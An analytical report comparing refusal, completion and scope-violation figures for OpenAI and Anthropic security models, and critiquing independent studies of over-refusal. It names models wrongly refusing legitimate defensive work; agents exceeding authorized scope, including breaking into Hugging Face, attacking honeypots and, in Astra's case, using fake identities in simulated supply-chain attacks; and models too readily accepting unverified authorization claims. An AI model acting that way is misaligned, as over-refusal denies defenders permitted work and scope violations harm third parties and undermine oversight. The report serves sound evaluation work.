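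OpenAI could compare the simulation with actual outcomes for GPT-5.5, and the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. An error of that size would turn a true refusal rate of 10% into an estimate of roughly 8% or 12%, which is accurate enough to help a customer choose between Blue and Red.

### Safety scores that don't measure false refusals

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI also reports that Sol's security safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, but gives no starting rate. Blocking could have risen from 0.1% of security requests to 1%, or from 5% to 50%, with very different consequences for defenders.

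"Potentially harmful" is also a broad category that could include legitimate dual-use work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold increase is therefore evidence of stricter safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much of the additional blocking was justified.

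Some of these safeguards work while the model is writing. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the internal activity of Sol and its smaller sibling, GPT-5.6 Terra, and can interrupt an unsafe answer. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe text, or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. An outside tester could therefore receive part of an answer before a block takes effect. If the tester saved the text without the block notice, the response could look like a partial refusal by the model.

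The card's standard tests for disallowed content use a score called "not_unsafe", which is the share of responses that don't violate OpenAI's policies. The score is reasonable for checking whether a model produces prohibited material, but it doesn't measure needless refusals, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, so they also don't measure how often those safeguards wrongly block requests or responses.

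OpenAI built this test set from difficult conversations in which its existing models hadn't yet given ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The August announcement doesn't include this warning, although a baseline of 1.5% makes one at least as necessary.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol does, including over longer interactions. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Resisting them is valuable, but this result doesn't show whether the model will help a defender who makes a plain, legitimate request. The false refusal rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same while jailbreaks became less successful.

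### Completing a request and doing the job

A model that answers 95% of requests may still write exploits that don't work. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than Sol on only two of the four tests of security skill in the August announcement.

| Test | What the model has to do | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Zero-day evaluation | Find new vulnerabilities in current open-source software and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
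| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Find serious flaws, demonstrate them and write a good report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench | Develop a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol |

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about. In the zero-day evaluation, OpenAI gave the models the current release of an open-source project and asked for exploits with the greatest possible impact and a technical report. The score covered the severity of the findings and the quality of the report, including whether the model judged the severity correctly. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead to its specialized training.

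The report-writing test uses software with at least one known vulnerability, though models can also earn points for finding new ones. Both GPT-5.6 models scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. This is a practical weakness in penetration testing, because the client needs a clear report to fix the problem.

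ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because more of the software's protections stay on and the model receives less information about the flaw. In the standard version, which limits an agent to 300 turns, Sol did best and used tokens more efficiently. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, which suggests GPT-5.6-Cyber needed more steps to make progress.

Sol's result on ExploitBench also limits what the refusal test can show. Sol with Daybreak Blue declined 98% of a set that includes exploit-chain development, yet it was the better of the two at developing exploits for V8, so it can't be refusing all exploit work. It might respond differently to a bare request for an attack tool than to a technical exercise in a test environment, or the refusal set might contain more sensitive targets. Giving Sol the same exploit task both as a bare request and as a technical exercise could settle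 this.

OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. The model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8 that could be chained together. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw and registered it as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also reports at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control.

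Google's fix is better evidence of skill than a completion rate, because Google needed a real flaw to fix. But OpenAI doesn't report giving Sol, the general-purpose model, the same projects and amount of computing time, so readers can't tell how many of these vulnerabilities Sol would have found. The findings also don't show how much the lower refusal rate contributed to the discoveries.

### GPT-6 Cyber and RemoteExploitBench

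OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, its November model, from GPT-6 Astra. On the RemoteExploitBench benchmark, Astra with Daybreak Blue reportedly refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Interpreting these two figures requires knowing how the model's system card defines a completed task.

If completing a task means producing a working exploit, the 95% is a success rate, and GPT-6 Cyber refused at most 5% of the tasks. It may have refused none, since all the failures could have been technical. If completing a task means only attempting it, the 95% is a completion rate like the one from August and doesn't show whether the exploits worked.

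Either way, a score of zero for Astra would measure its willingness rather than its skill. Outside testing supports this reading. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the security company Irregular found Astra and GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI, however, says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenge set.

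GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95.0% and GPT-6 Cyber's reported 95% come from different tests, so the similarity doesn't mean that the two models refuse equally often.

GPT-6 Cyber has also produced results that outsiders could check. Riley reports that an early campaign on the Firefox browser found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla has since released fixes for many of them. As with V8, this shows that the model can do valuable work, but it doesn't show how much of that work Astra would have refused.

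### Staying within authorized scope

A refusal test checks only the model's answer to a request. An agent that accepts the request goes on to take many actions, any of which could affect a system whose owner never agreed to a security test. A model could complete every permitted request and still be dangerous if it attacks neighboring systems whenever the approved target proves difficult.

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

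OpenAI has also described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden string of text. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute gave the agents live internet access to download tools, and it switched off the filters on security requests to measure the models' underlying ability. It identified 19 events in which agents went out of bounds. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another company.

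Filters and refusals would probably have stopped some of this work before it began. Removing them for an approved customer therefore makes it more important that the model itself stays within its limits. The GPT-5.6 system card also gives reason for concern, because it reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks, sometimes by taking actions nobody had requested, although this remained rare.

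For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the Hugging Face incident. A honeypot is a decoy system that is deliberately easy to attack. According to Riley, the test gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with supporting services that are easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation of scope.

GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of graded runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, a relative reduction of nearly 99%. These runs did not include the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when it deploys the model. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

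The improvement is too large to be explained by rounding or a few lucky runs. If 0.07% is a simple share of runs, OpenAI must have graded at least 1,334, because one violation in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. The additional benefit of the safety instructions is much less certain. If the 0.07% were one violation in 1,400 runs and the instructions had no effect, another 1,400 runs with the instructions would still have about a 37% chance of showing no violations.

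Even a small rate can also produce several violations when customers run many agents. At 0.07%, 10,000 runs under similar conditions would produce about seven violations, compared with about 551 at the older model's rate. Violations could be rarer in practice because most real assignments probably include fewer easy but forbidden targets than the honeypot, though one attack on a hospital's live patient records could do more harm than hundreds of attacks on decoys.

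The honeypot tests only part of authorized scope. A client may approve a test of a server but forbid deleting data or interrupting service. An agent that crashed the approved server would break the agreement without touching a decoy. A broader scope test would include forbidden actions on permitted systems and permissions that change during the work.

A scope test also needs a completion rate, because a cautious model could appear better at respecting limits simply by doing less work. A model that refuses every assignment, for example, will never attack the wrong system. Useful results would include the share of runs in which the model accepted the job, the share in which it finished, and the violation rate among accepted runs.

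OpenAI's other scope figures vary widely. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went outside its approved target in 48% of cases, while Astra's rate was 0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, had a violation rate of only 5.51% in the honeypot test. Either the tests differ considerably or the additional training changed the model's behavior, so ranking all four models by these percentages would be unwise.

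Astra's 0% also didn't hold in every setting. According to Socket, Astra's system card describes independent evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply chain attacks, which compromise software to reach its users. The targets were maintainers of open-source projects, and Astra created fake identities to carry out the attempts. Since OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber from Astra, customers have good reason to want independent scope tests of the new model, with different targets and temptations from those in OpenAI's honeypot.

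## Anthropic's tests of help and refusal

Anthropic publishes the kind of control that OpenAI left out of its August results. Its system cards for recent Claude models report separate test scores for security requests the model should refuse and those it should help with.

### Two groups of 61 requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a test with two groups of 61 prompts. The first group contains malicious prompts that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as requests to create malware, write code for denial-of-service attacks or build software that monitors people without their consent. The second group contains "dual-use and benign" prompts, which are sensitive but allowed by Anthropic. The model might have to run network reconnaissance tools, which map the machines and services on a network, or analyze the output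 of a penetration test. Anthropic gives the model each prompt ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs.

The model works as an agent in Claude Code with the usual system prompt and the standard tools, which let it carry out a task as well as write about it. Anthropic omits the additional safeguards that customers may encounter, including the system-level filter, so the scores measure trained refusals in this one setting.

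Anthropic calls the second group's score a "success rate", but its commentary refers to how often the model assisted. The score is probably a completion rate that counts answers whether or not the code worked. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't cover who wrote the prompts, who or what judged the responses, or how partial answers were scored.

These prompts are not matched. A request for malware differs from a request to analyze a penetration test in subject, wording and danger, so a model could do well just by recognizing obviously criminal requests. The hospital engineer's request for a working exploit to check a patch is harder to classify than any of the published examples.

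### Scores for recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the same test. Anthropic then updated the test and rescored three of the models for the September card. Fable 5.1 has no separate row because it is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, which the test leaves off.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, July | Malicious requests refused, September | Permitted requests completed, July | Permitted requests completed, September |
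|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 90.3% | – | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 90.7% | 99.64% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 83.6% | 99.82% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 90.7% | 91.55% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | – | 99.82% | – |

Opus 5's September refusal score corresponds to 510 refusals in 610 runs, so the model complied with a malicious request 100 times. The average would be the same whether the model always answered ten prompts and refused the rest, or had a modest chance of answering each prompt. In the first case, an attacker would get reliable help with a few tasks. In the second, an attacker could get help with almost anything by asking several times.

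Repeating each prompt ten times may also make the scores look more precise than they are. If a model always gave the same response to the same prompt, Mythos 5.1's 90.3% would rest on only 61 observations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. If all 610 runs were independent, the interval would be about 88% to 92%. Either way, the 0.4-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 is weak evidence of a real difference.

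The update to the test had a much larger effect. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on permitted requests fell from 8.45% to 3.1%, a relative reduction of 63%, and Anthropic attributes such differences to changes in the evaluation. Opus 5's refusal rate on malicious requests fell by more than five points for the same reason. Someone comparing one model's July score with another's September score could easily mistake the effect of the updated test for a difference between the models.

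The update reverses the order of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. One simple way to combine the scores is to take the share of permitted requests that a model completes and subtract the share of malicious requests that it doesn't refuse. A model that treats both groups alike gets 0, and one that makes no mistakes gets 100. Opus 5 scored higher in July (88.8 to 83.9), but Sonnet 5 scored higher in September (87.6 to 83.3), so it's unclear which is better at telling the two groups apart.

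### More refusals of both kinds

Sonnet 5's results show why both scores are necessary. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Of the four models in the July results, Sonnet 5 refused the largest share of malicious requests. It also refused about one in 12 permitted requests, compared with about one in 550 for Opus 5.

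The tradeoff from this caution depends on how common malicious requests are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious and the July rates apply to all of them. Sonnet 5 would refuse about three more malicious requests than Opus 5, and about 820 more permitted ones. At the September rates, it would refuse about seven more malicious requests and 277 more permitted ones. That might be worthwhile if one of those seven requests would have led to a serious attack, but many defenders would notice the 277 extra refusals of permitted requests.

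Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later in September. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model had the highest rate of helping with dual-use and benign security tasks among the models tested, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. If the comparison included Opus 5 and used the same version of the test as the September 1 card, Opus 5.5 refused no more than 83.6% of malicious requests. Opus 5 already completed nearly every permitted request, so Opus 5.5 had little room to become more helpful on this test, and its greater willingness may have mostly added risk.

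Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, was probably a little more cautious than its successors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. In the July results, Mythos 5 refused slightly more malicious requests than Opus 4.8 and completed slightly fewer permitted ones. If the order was the same in the earlier test, Mythos Preview refused still more malicious requests and completed still fewer permitted ones. Later updates to the test make the size of the difference hard to estimate.

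### Added instructions and different tasks

The July and September cards give Claude Code test results only with the default system prompt, so they don't show how much that prompt contributes. Anthropic's broader safety tests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, give some indication. Anthropic runs them once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from its consumer website, which includes safety instructions.

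Anthropic reports that Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful requests with the prompt, up from 96.94% without it. The model also refused 0.49% of benign requests with the prompt, up from 0.01%. Fable 5 made few mistakes even without the prompt, and the requests covered subjects as different as illegal drugs and violent extremism, so the effect on security work could be larger or smaller. But the pattern matches the OR-Bench finding that a safety-oriented prompt increases refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

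Instructions from the user can have the opposite effect. In its automated audit of model behavior, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it can't verify and to cooperate with misuse. Yet Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious requests in the Claude Code test, so a model can be good at declining openly malicious requests and still be too trusting when someone claims to have permission. For a restricted security model, being too trusting may be the more serious weakness, because an attacker who has taken over an approved account would have good reason to make such claims.

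The ranking also depends on the task. In a separate Anthropic test, models control a simulated computer and are given 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting data on people without authorization. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of these tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, although Opus 5 had the lower refusal rate in Claude Code. This test has no permitted tasks for comparison.

### What the filter blocks

Outside these tests, customers' conversations also go through the filter, which Anthropic describes as having two stages. First, a small detector called a probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

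Anthropic's policy for the filter sorts security work into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, lower-risk dual use and benign use. For ordinary customers, the filter is supposed to block the first two categories, which Anthropic describes as work where the skills are more useful to attackers than to defenders. It should allow the other two. Benign use includes secure coding, patching known vulnerabilities, incident response and defensive configuration.

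Any customer can use Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The filter still blocks the same search in compiled software, because Anthropic considers it more often used for attacks. People who have the source code are often the program's developers, while an attacker may have only the compiled version. But a hospital checking the software in an infusion pump may also have only the compiled version, and Anthropic acknowledges that some searches of compiled software are innocent.

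Anthropic lifts some of these blocks for users approved through the Cyber Verification Program. In July, it offered approved defenders exemptions for vulnerability research and bug bounty hunting (looking for flaws in return for a reward). Enterprise customers could also apply for an exemption for penetration testing. Since October, these exemptions have depended on the access tier, and only Red Team Access allows exploit development. Prohibited uses remain blocked in every tier.

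Defense Access partly makes up for the filter's mistakes. It covers incident response, which the filter's policy treats as benign, so ordinary customers should never need approval for it. Malware analysis is less clear, because Anthropic warns on its help page that the filter may interrupt it for ordinary customers but doesn't specify whether such blocks are intended. The block on AppSec Santa's attempt to read a worm's installation script could have been either a correct application of the policy or an error.

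The filter now also covers cheaper models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Sonnet 5.5, released on September 28, was the first Sonnet model with the security safeguards that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. A customer who moved from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 could therefore have more requests blocked, even if training made the new model more willing to help.

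### How often the filter blocks legitimate work

Anthropic also measures the filter's recall, the share of harmful examples it flags, and the share of harmless work it blocks. Fable 5.1's filter "fully saturates" the recall test, meaning it catches essentially all of the harmful examples.

For that second figure, Anthropic sampled real security conversations with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Opus 5.5 also has a temporarily wider margin, so a customer who upgrades from Opus 5 could run into more blocks even though both filters enforce the same policy.

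Real conversations reflect defenders' experience better than invented prompts do, but this sample probably leaves out the hardest cases. A session in which someone patches a flaw and then tests the patch with an exploit might not count as purely defensive. Customers who have learned what the filter blocks may also have stopped asking for it. And if the language model that selects the conversations makes the same errors as the filter in applying the policy, some wrongful blocks will be missing from the results.

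Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than most defenders would, as a block on a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". Blocking an authorized penetration tester who hasn't yet joined the verification program therefore counts as correct. In an invented example, a security team sends 900 defensive requests and 100 legitimate requests for exploit work. The filter blocks 18 of the defensive requests and all of the exploit requests. The false-positive rate is 2% by Anthropic's definition, but the filter has blocked 11.8% of the team's legitimate requests.

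When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This overall figure covers all subjects, including biology, and all customers, most of whom probably never ask about hacking. A security team could therefore see a much higher rate. For example, if safeguards triggered in 5% of all sessions and those sessions all fell within the same tenth, half the sessions in that tenth would be affected.

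A more useful estimate comes from comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A footnote attributes the gap to security safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to security. The two models are otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the safeguards' effect. An interrupted attempt can lower the score by at most one solved task, so the safeguards must have affected at least about 5% of attempts, unless chance accounts for part of the gap. The real share is probably higher, because Fable 5.1 would still have solved some of the affected tasks.

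It could do so because, on most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes a flagged request to the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead. OpenAI similarly rerouted requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 perform very differently on advanced security work. Anthropic found that the filter consistently triggered on all its tests of hacking ability, which left Fable 5.1 performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8 with safeguards off, so an ordinary customer might get even less from Opus 4.8 if its own filter was triggered.

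None of these figures shows how often the filter blocks customers in each access tier. The July and September 1 cards came out before Anthropic introduced its three tiers, and the program's help page gives no block rates for any tier.

### Comparison with a single completion rate

Mythos 5.1 scored 98.4% on Anthropic's test of help and refused 90.3% of malicious requests, so its willingness to help is clearly selective, at least when the malicious requests are easy to recognize. GPT-5.6-Cyber's completion rate of 95.0% can't show whether that model is also selective.

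But Anthropic's permitted requests appear much easier than OpenAI's. Nearly all recent Claude models complete almost all of them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol declined 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests even with Daybreak Blue. So the scores of 98.4% and 95.0% don't show that Mythos 5.1 refuses less than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Claude models might refuse many of OpenAI's requests, and Sol might complete nearly all of Anthropic's.

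The more serious limitation is that Anthropic's test is run with the filter off, and the filter is what changes when a customer is approved. A test of trained refusals can detect the extra training in OpenAI's security models, but not the looser filter that Anthropic gives approved customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the November releases are also a single model with two sets of safeguards. An ordinary account and a Red Team account would therefore get the same two scores, however much they differ in everyday use.

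Anthropic could measure that difference with the prompts it already has. It could run all 122 through an ordinary account and through each access tier, with the normal safeguards on, and calculate the completion and refusal rates for each. It should record answers from Opus 4.8 separately. Anthropic would also need to add harder permitted requests, such as exploits for authorized tests, because those are what customers seek approval for. The refusal rate for the 61 malicious prompts should be about as high in every tier as in an ordinary account, since approval doesn't permit any of that work.

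## Independent experiments on refused security requests

Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the main independent study of refused security work, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, in March 2026. Its requests came from people defending live systems, so it is more realistic than most developers' tests. But it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, so its results don't show how GPT-5.6-Cyber or any other restricted model behaves.

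### Requests from a defense competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep systems running while professional red teams attack them. Campbell and colleagues analyzed 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one request and one answer, and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues don't specify whether all three models received the same requests, so differences between the requests could explain part of this range.

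Some of the students' defensive work still looked like an attack. One published example is a request for a tool that tries default passwords across a network, to train a team for a try-out. A red team might make the same request.

The program that labeled the responses searched for typical refusal phrases. Scale AI's two accounts conflict on what the program counted. According to the paper, the 12.2% includes flat refusals, deflections and answers too generic to use. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals and says it would be higher with degraded answers included.

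The paper treats its refusal rates as upper bounds because the program flagged more responses as refusals than people did in the hand-checked sample. The upper-bound claim is doubtful because the sample's error rates don't fit the full dataset.

The program can also miss refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, gives "I can't fulfill that request" as the standard refusal of Llama 3.1 8B. None of the search phrases in the competition study would match that wording. If the related Llama-3.3-70B often used it, its true refusal rate was higher than 6.6%.

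Newer models vary the wording of their refusals more and tend to give reasons, so anyone repeating the study with 2026 models would need a better judge. A language model is the obvious choice, but a content filter may stop it from labeling sensitive material, as happened to Claude Opus 4.8 with some of the examples in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*.

### Are security words the cause?

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security-sensitive words and 11.2% of those that didn't, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests with a list of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They call the requests without these words "semantically equivalent", but they didn't compare pairs of requests with the same meaning. A request to write an exploit and a request to restart a mail server would fall into different groups, and they differ in much more than vocabulary.

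The published percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word. These requests account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none of the words.

Another analysis in the paper fits this pattern better. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the listed words and statements of authorization scored 0.572. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react more to a request's general similarity to harmful content than to individual words. That seems plausible, although students who sent nearly identical requests several times would also have made refusals easier to predict.

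Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means configuring a system to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis.

These categories also came from keyword searches. The search for malware analysis included "virus", which also appears in "antivirus", so a request to install antivirus software could end up in that category. The paper doesn't give the number of requests in each category. The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could mean 7 refusals in 16 requests or 70 in 160. With 16 requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 67%, so system hardening might not have the highest rate.

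### Does stating authorization backfire?

The study's most surprising result is that the models refused more often when users signaled that they had authorization, for example by saying "blue team" (a name for defenders). The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a signal and 11.6% of requests without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks, or may take them as a sign that the task is dangerous.

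This comparison can't establish the cause. Students may have mentioned the competition mainly when their request sounded suspicious, in which case the request itself could have led to the refusal. The list of signals was also broad and included "competition", "our network" and "defender", which is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus program.

The highest rate in the paper, 50.0%, is for requests with both an authorization signal and a security-sensitive word. The other published rates imply that this group contained only about ten requests. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

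Campbell and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had a language model remove the authorization signals from requests while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence of cause, but it has two weaknesses:

- **Other changes in wording.** In the published example, the rewritten request also differs from the original in ways that have nothing to do with authorization.
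- **Chance.** The appendix describes rewriting requests that a model had already refused. If the researchers retried only those requests, the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall. As Larsen's repeated tests showed, a model may answer on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

Sending the original requests again would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance. The researchers could also have added a statement of authorization to requests that lacked one. Without these checks, the experiment suggests that stating authorization caused some refusals in these three models, but it doesn't show how many.

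Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on criminal law in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four small open models 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects such as violence, sending each request once by itself and once after a claim such as "I'm a defense lawyer". They also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the differences.

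Three of the four models refused significantly more often after the claim. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused 21 of the 1,000 requests without the claim, and its refusal rate barely changed with it. The researchers then tested paragraphs from Swiss court judgments, introduced by a claim to work for a supreme court. In English, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, but Gemma 4's remained below 1%.

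Claiming a professional role can make at least some small models refuse requests, but it's less clear that the claimed authority is the reason. The main comparison didn't include a neutral introduction, such as "I am a gardener", and mentioning a criminal court may simply make a request sound more dangerous.

Other models react the opposite way. Linder and colleagues found that leading models could go from refusing a request to answering it when only the introduction changed, and Anthropic's own audit found Mythos 5.1 somewhat too willing to accept claims of authorization. Both results are consistent with the competition study, because the effect of such a claim can differ between models and requests.

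Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models carry out 400 penetration tests on a practice server. The instructions described the work as authorized, and no run ended in a refusal. The experiment can't show how well the claim of authorization worked, because it had no comparison group without the claim, and the test software repeated the claim if a model refused at the start.

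Erdem's first draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. The full logs later showed that all 91 supposed refusals were errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

Campbell argues that authorization should come from the system instead of the user's message. *SudoBench* (2026) tests agents when the software tells them whether a user has logged in and what that user may do. It examines 500 correct refusals. The agent cited the missing permission or other authorization information in 71.8% of them and gave an unrelated explanation in 10.0%. The rest were ambiguous, so up to 28% may have happened for the wrong reason. The check covered only correct refusals, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignored a missing permission.

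### A better design from biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is about biological research, but its design would suit security well. It contains 141 requests in 47 groups of three. Each group repeats a protein-design task with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. The benign target is an ordinary human protein, and the dual-use target comes from a dangerous organism or is a toxin.

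The researchers sent every request five times to each of 19 models, with the same system prompt. Three language models judged most of the responses, and none of them judged a model from its own company. The researchers also included 15 control requests that models should refuse, all for explicitly harmful results with no defensive or medical purpose.

The matching isn't perfect. In the published example, the benign and dual-use versions also differ in the software named and the binding strength requested. Still, requests within a group are much more alike than the two groups in the competition study are.

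Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Five of the models show why this overall rate is a poor way to rank them:

| Model | All 141 requests | Benign | Dual-use | Should-refuse controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
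| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues rank models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 ranks first with 0.787. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate but scores only 0.038, because it refused nearly everything, including harmless requests.

This ranking counts a refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though those requests described legitimate research. This version of the score would therefore penalize a restricted security model for answering the requests it is meant to answer. Using the should-refuse controls as the risky requests avoids the problem and raises Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score from 0.132 to 0.922. The *RefusalBench* leaderboard, run by the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, now ranks models this way.

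Gemini may still disappoint a researcher. It fully answered only 16.2% of the dual-use requests and partly answered another 64.3%.

The benchmark also measures any safeguards around a model. Every refusal by a Claude model on the controls came from a filter, and 99.8% of the Claude refusals in the main test cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the high refusal rates to Anthropic's service as a whole, not to the models alone.

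### Adapting it to security

A security version could start with 47 tasks, such as writing an exploit to check a patch. Each task would have three targets: an isolated practice machine, a server the user owns, and a server whose owner has forbidden testing. The tester would send all 141 requests from both an ordinary account and an approved one. Sending each request five times from each account would produce 1,410 responses.

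Permission is the difficult part to describe. The organism named in the request largely determines the risk in the biology test, but in security the crucial fact is often whether the target's owner has agreed, which the model can't check. The tester would therefore need to run the requests with and without a statement of authorization, separately from changing the account. Otherwise, the tester couldn't tell which change caused a drop in refusals.

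Matched requests also make the analysis more sensitive, because the tester can count how many outcomes change. Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 on 703 matched attempts. The newer model refused 112 that the older one had answered, and the reverse happened once. Nearly all the newly refused requests were benign, so the update made the model stricter without making it better at recognizing dangerous requests. Testers could use the same method to compare approved and unapproved accounts, identifying which requests approval unlocks and whether any of them should have stayed blocked.

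### Tests of newer models

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice what they are attacking. The researchers gave eight models web-hacking tasks connected with government, healthcare, power and transportation. Some tasks used simple practice servers behind the web addresses of real organizations. Others used realistic copies of live websites with vulnerable pages added. The researchers wanted agents to inspect the target first, then refuse if it appeared to be real critical infrastructure.

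The researchers wanted models to refuse tasks on the realistic sites but not on the practice servers, and most did poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, refusing every task on the practice servers and none on the realistic sites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the realistic tasks. GPT-5.2 refused 62%, but usually without inspecting the site first. Only 18 of 800 runs ended with an agent recognizing the target and refusing.

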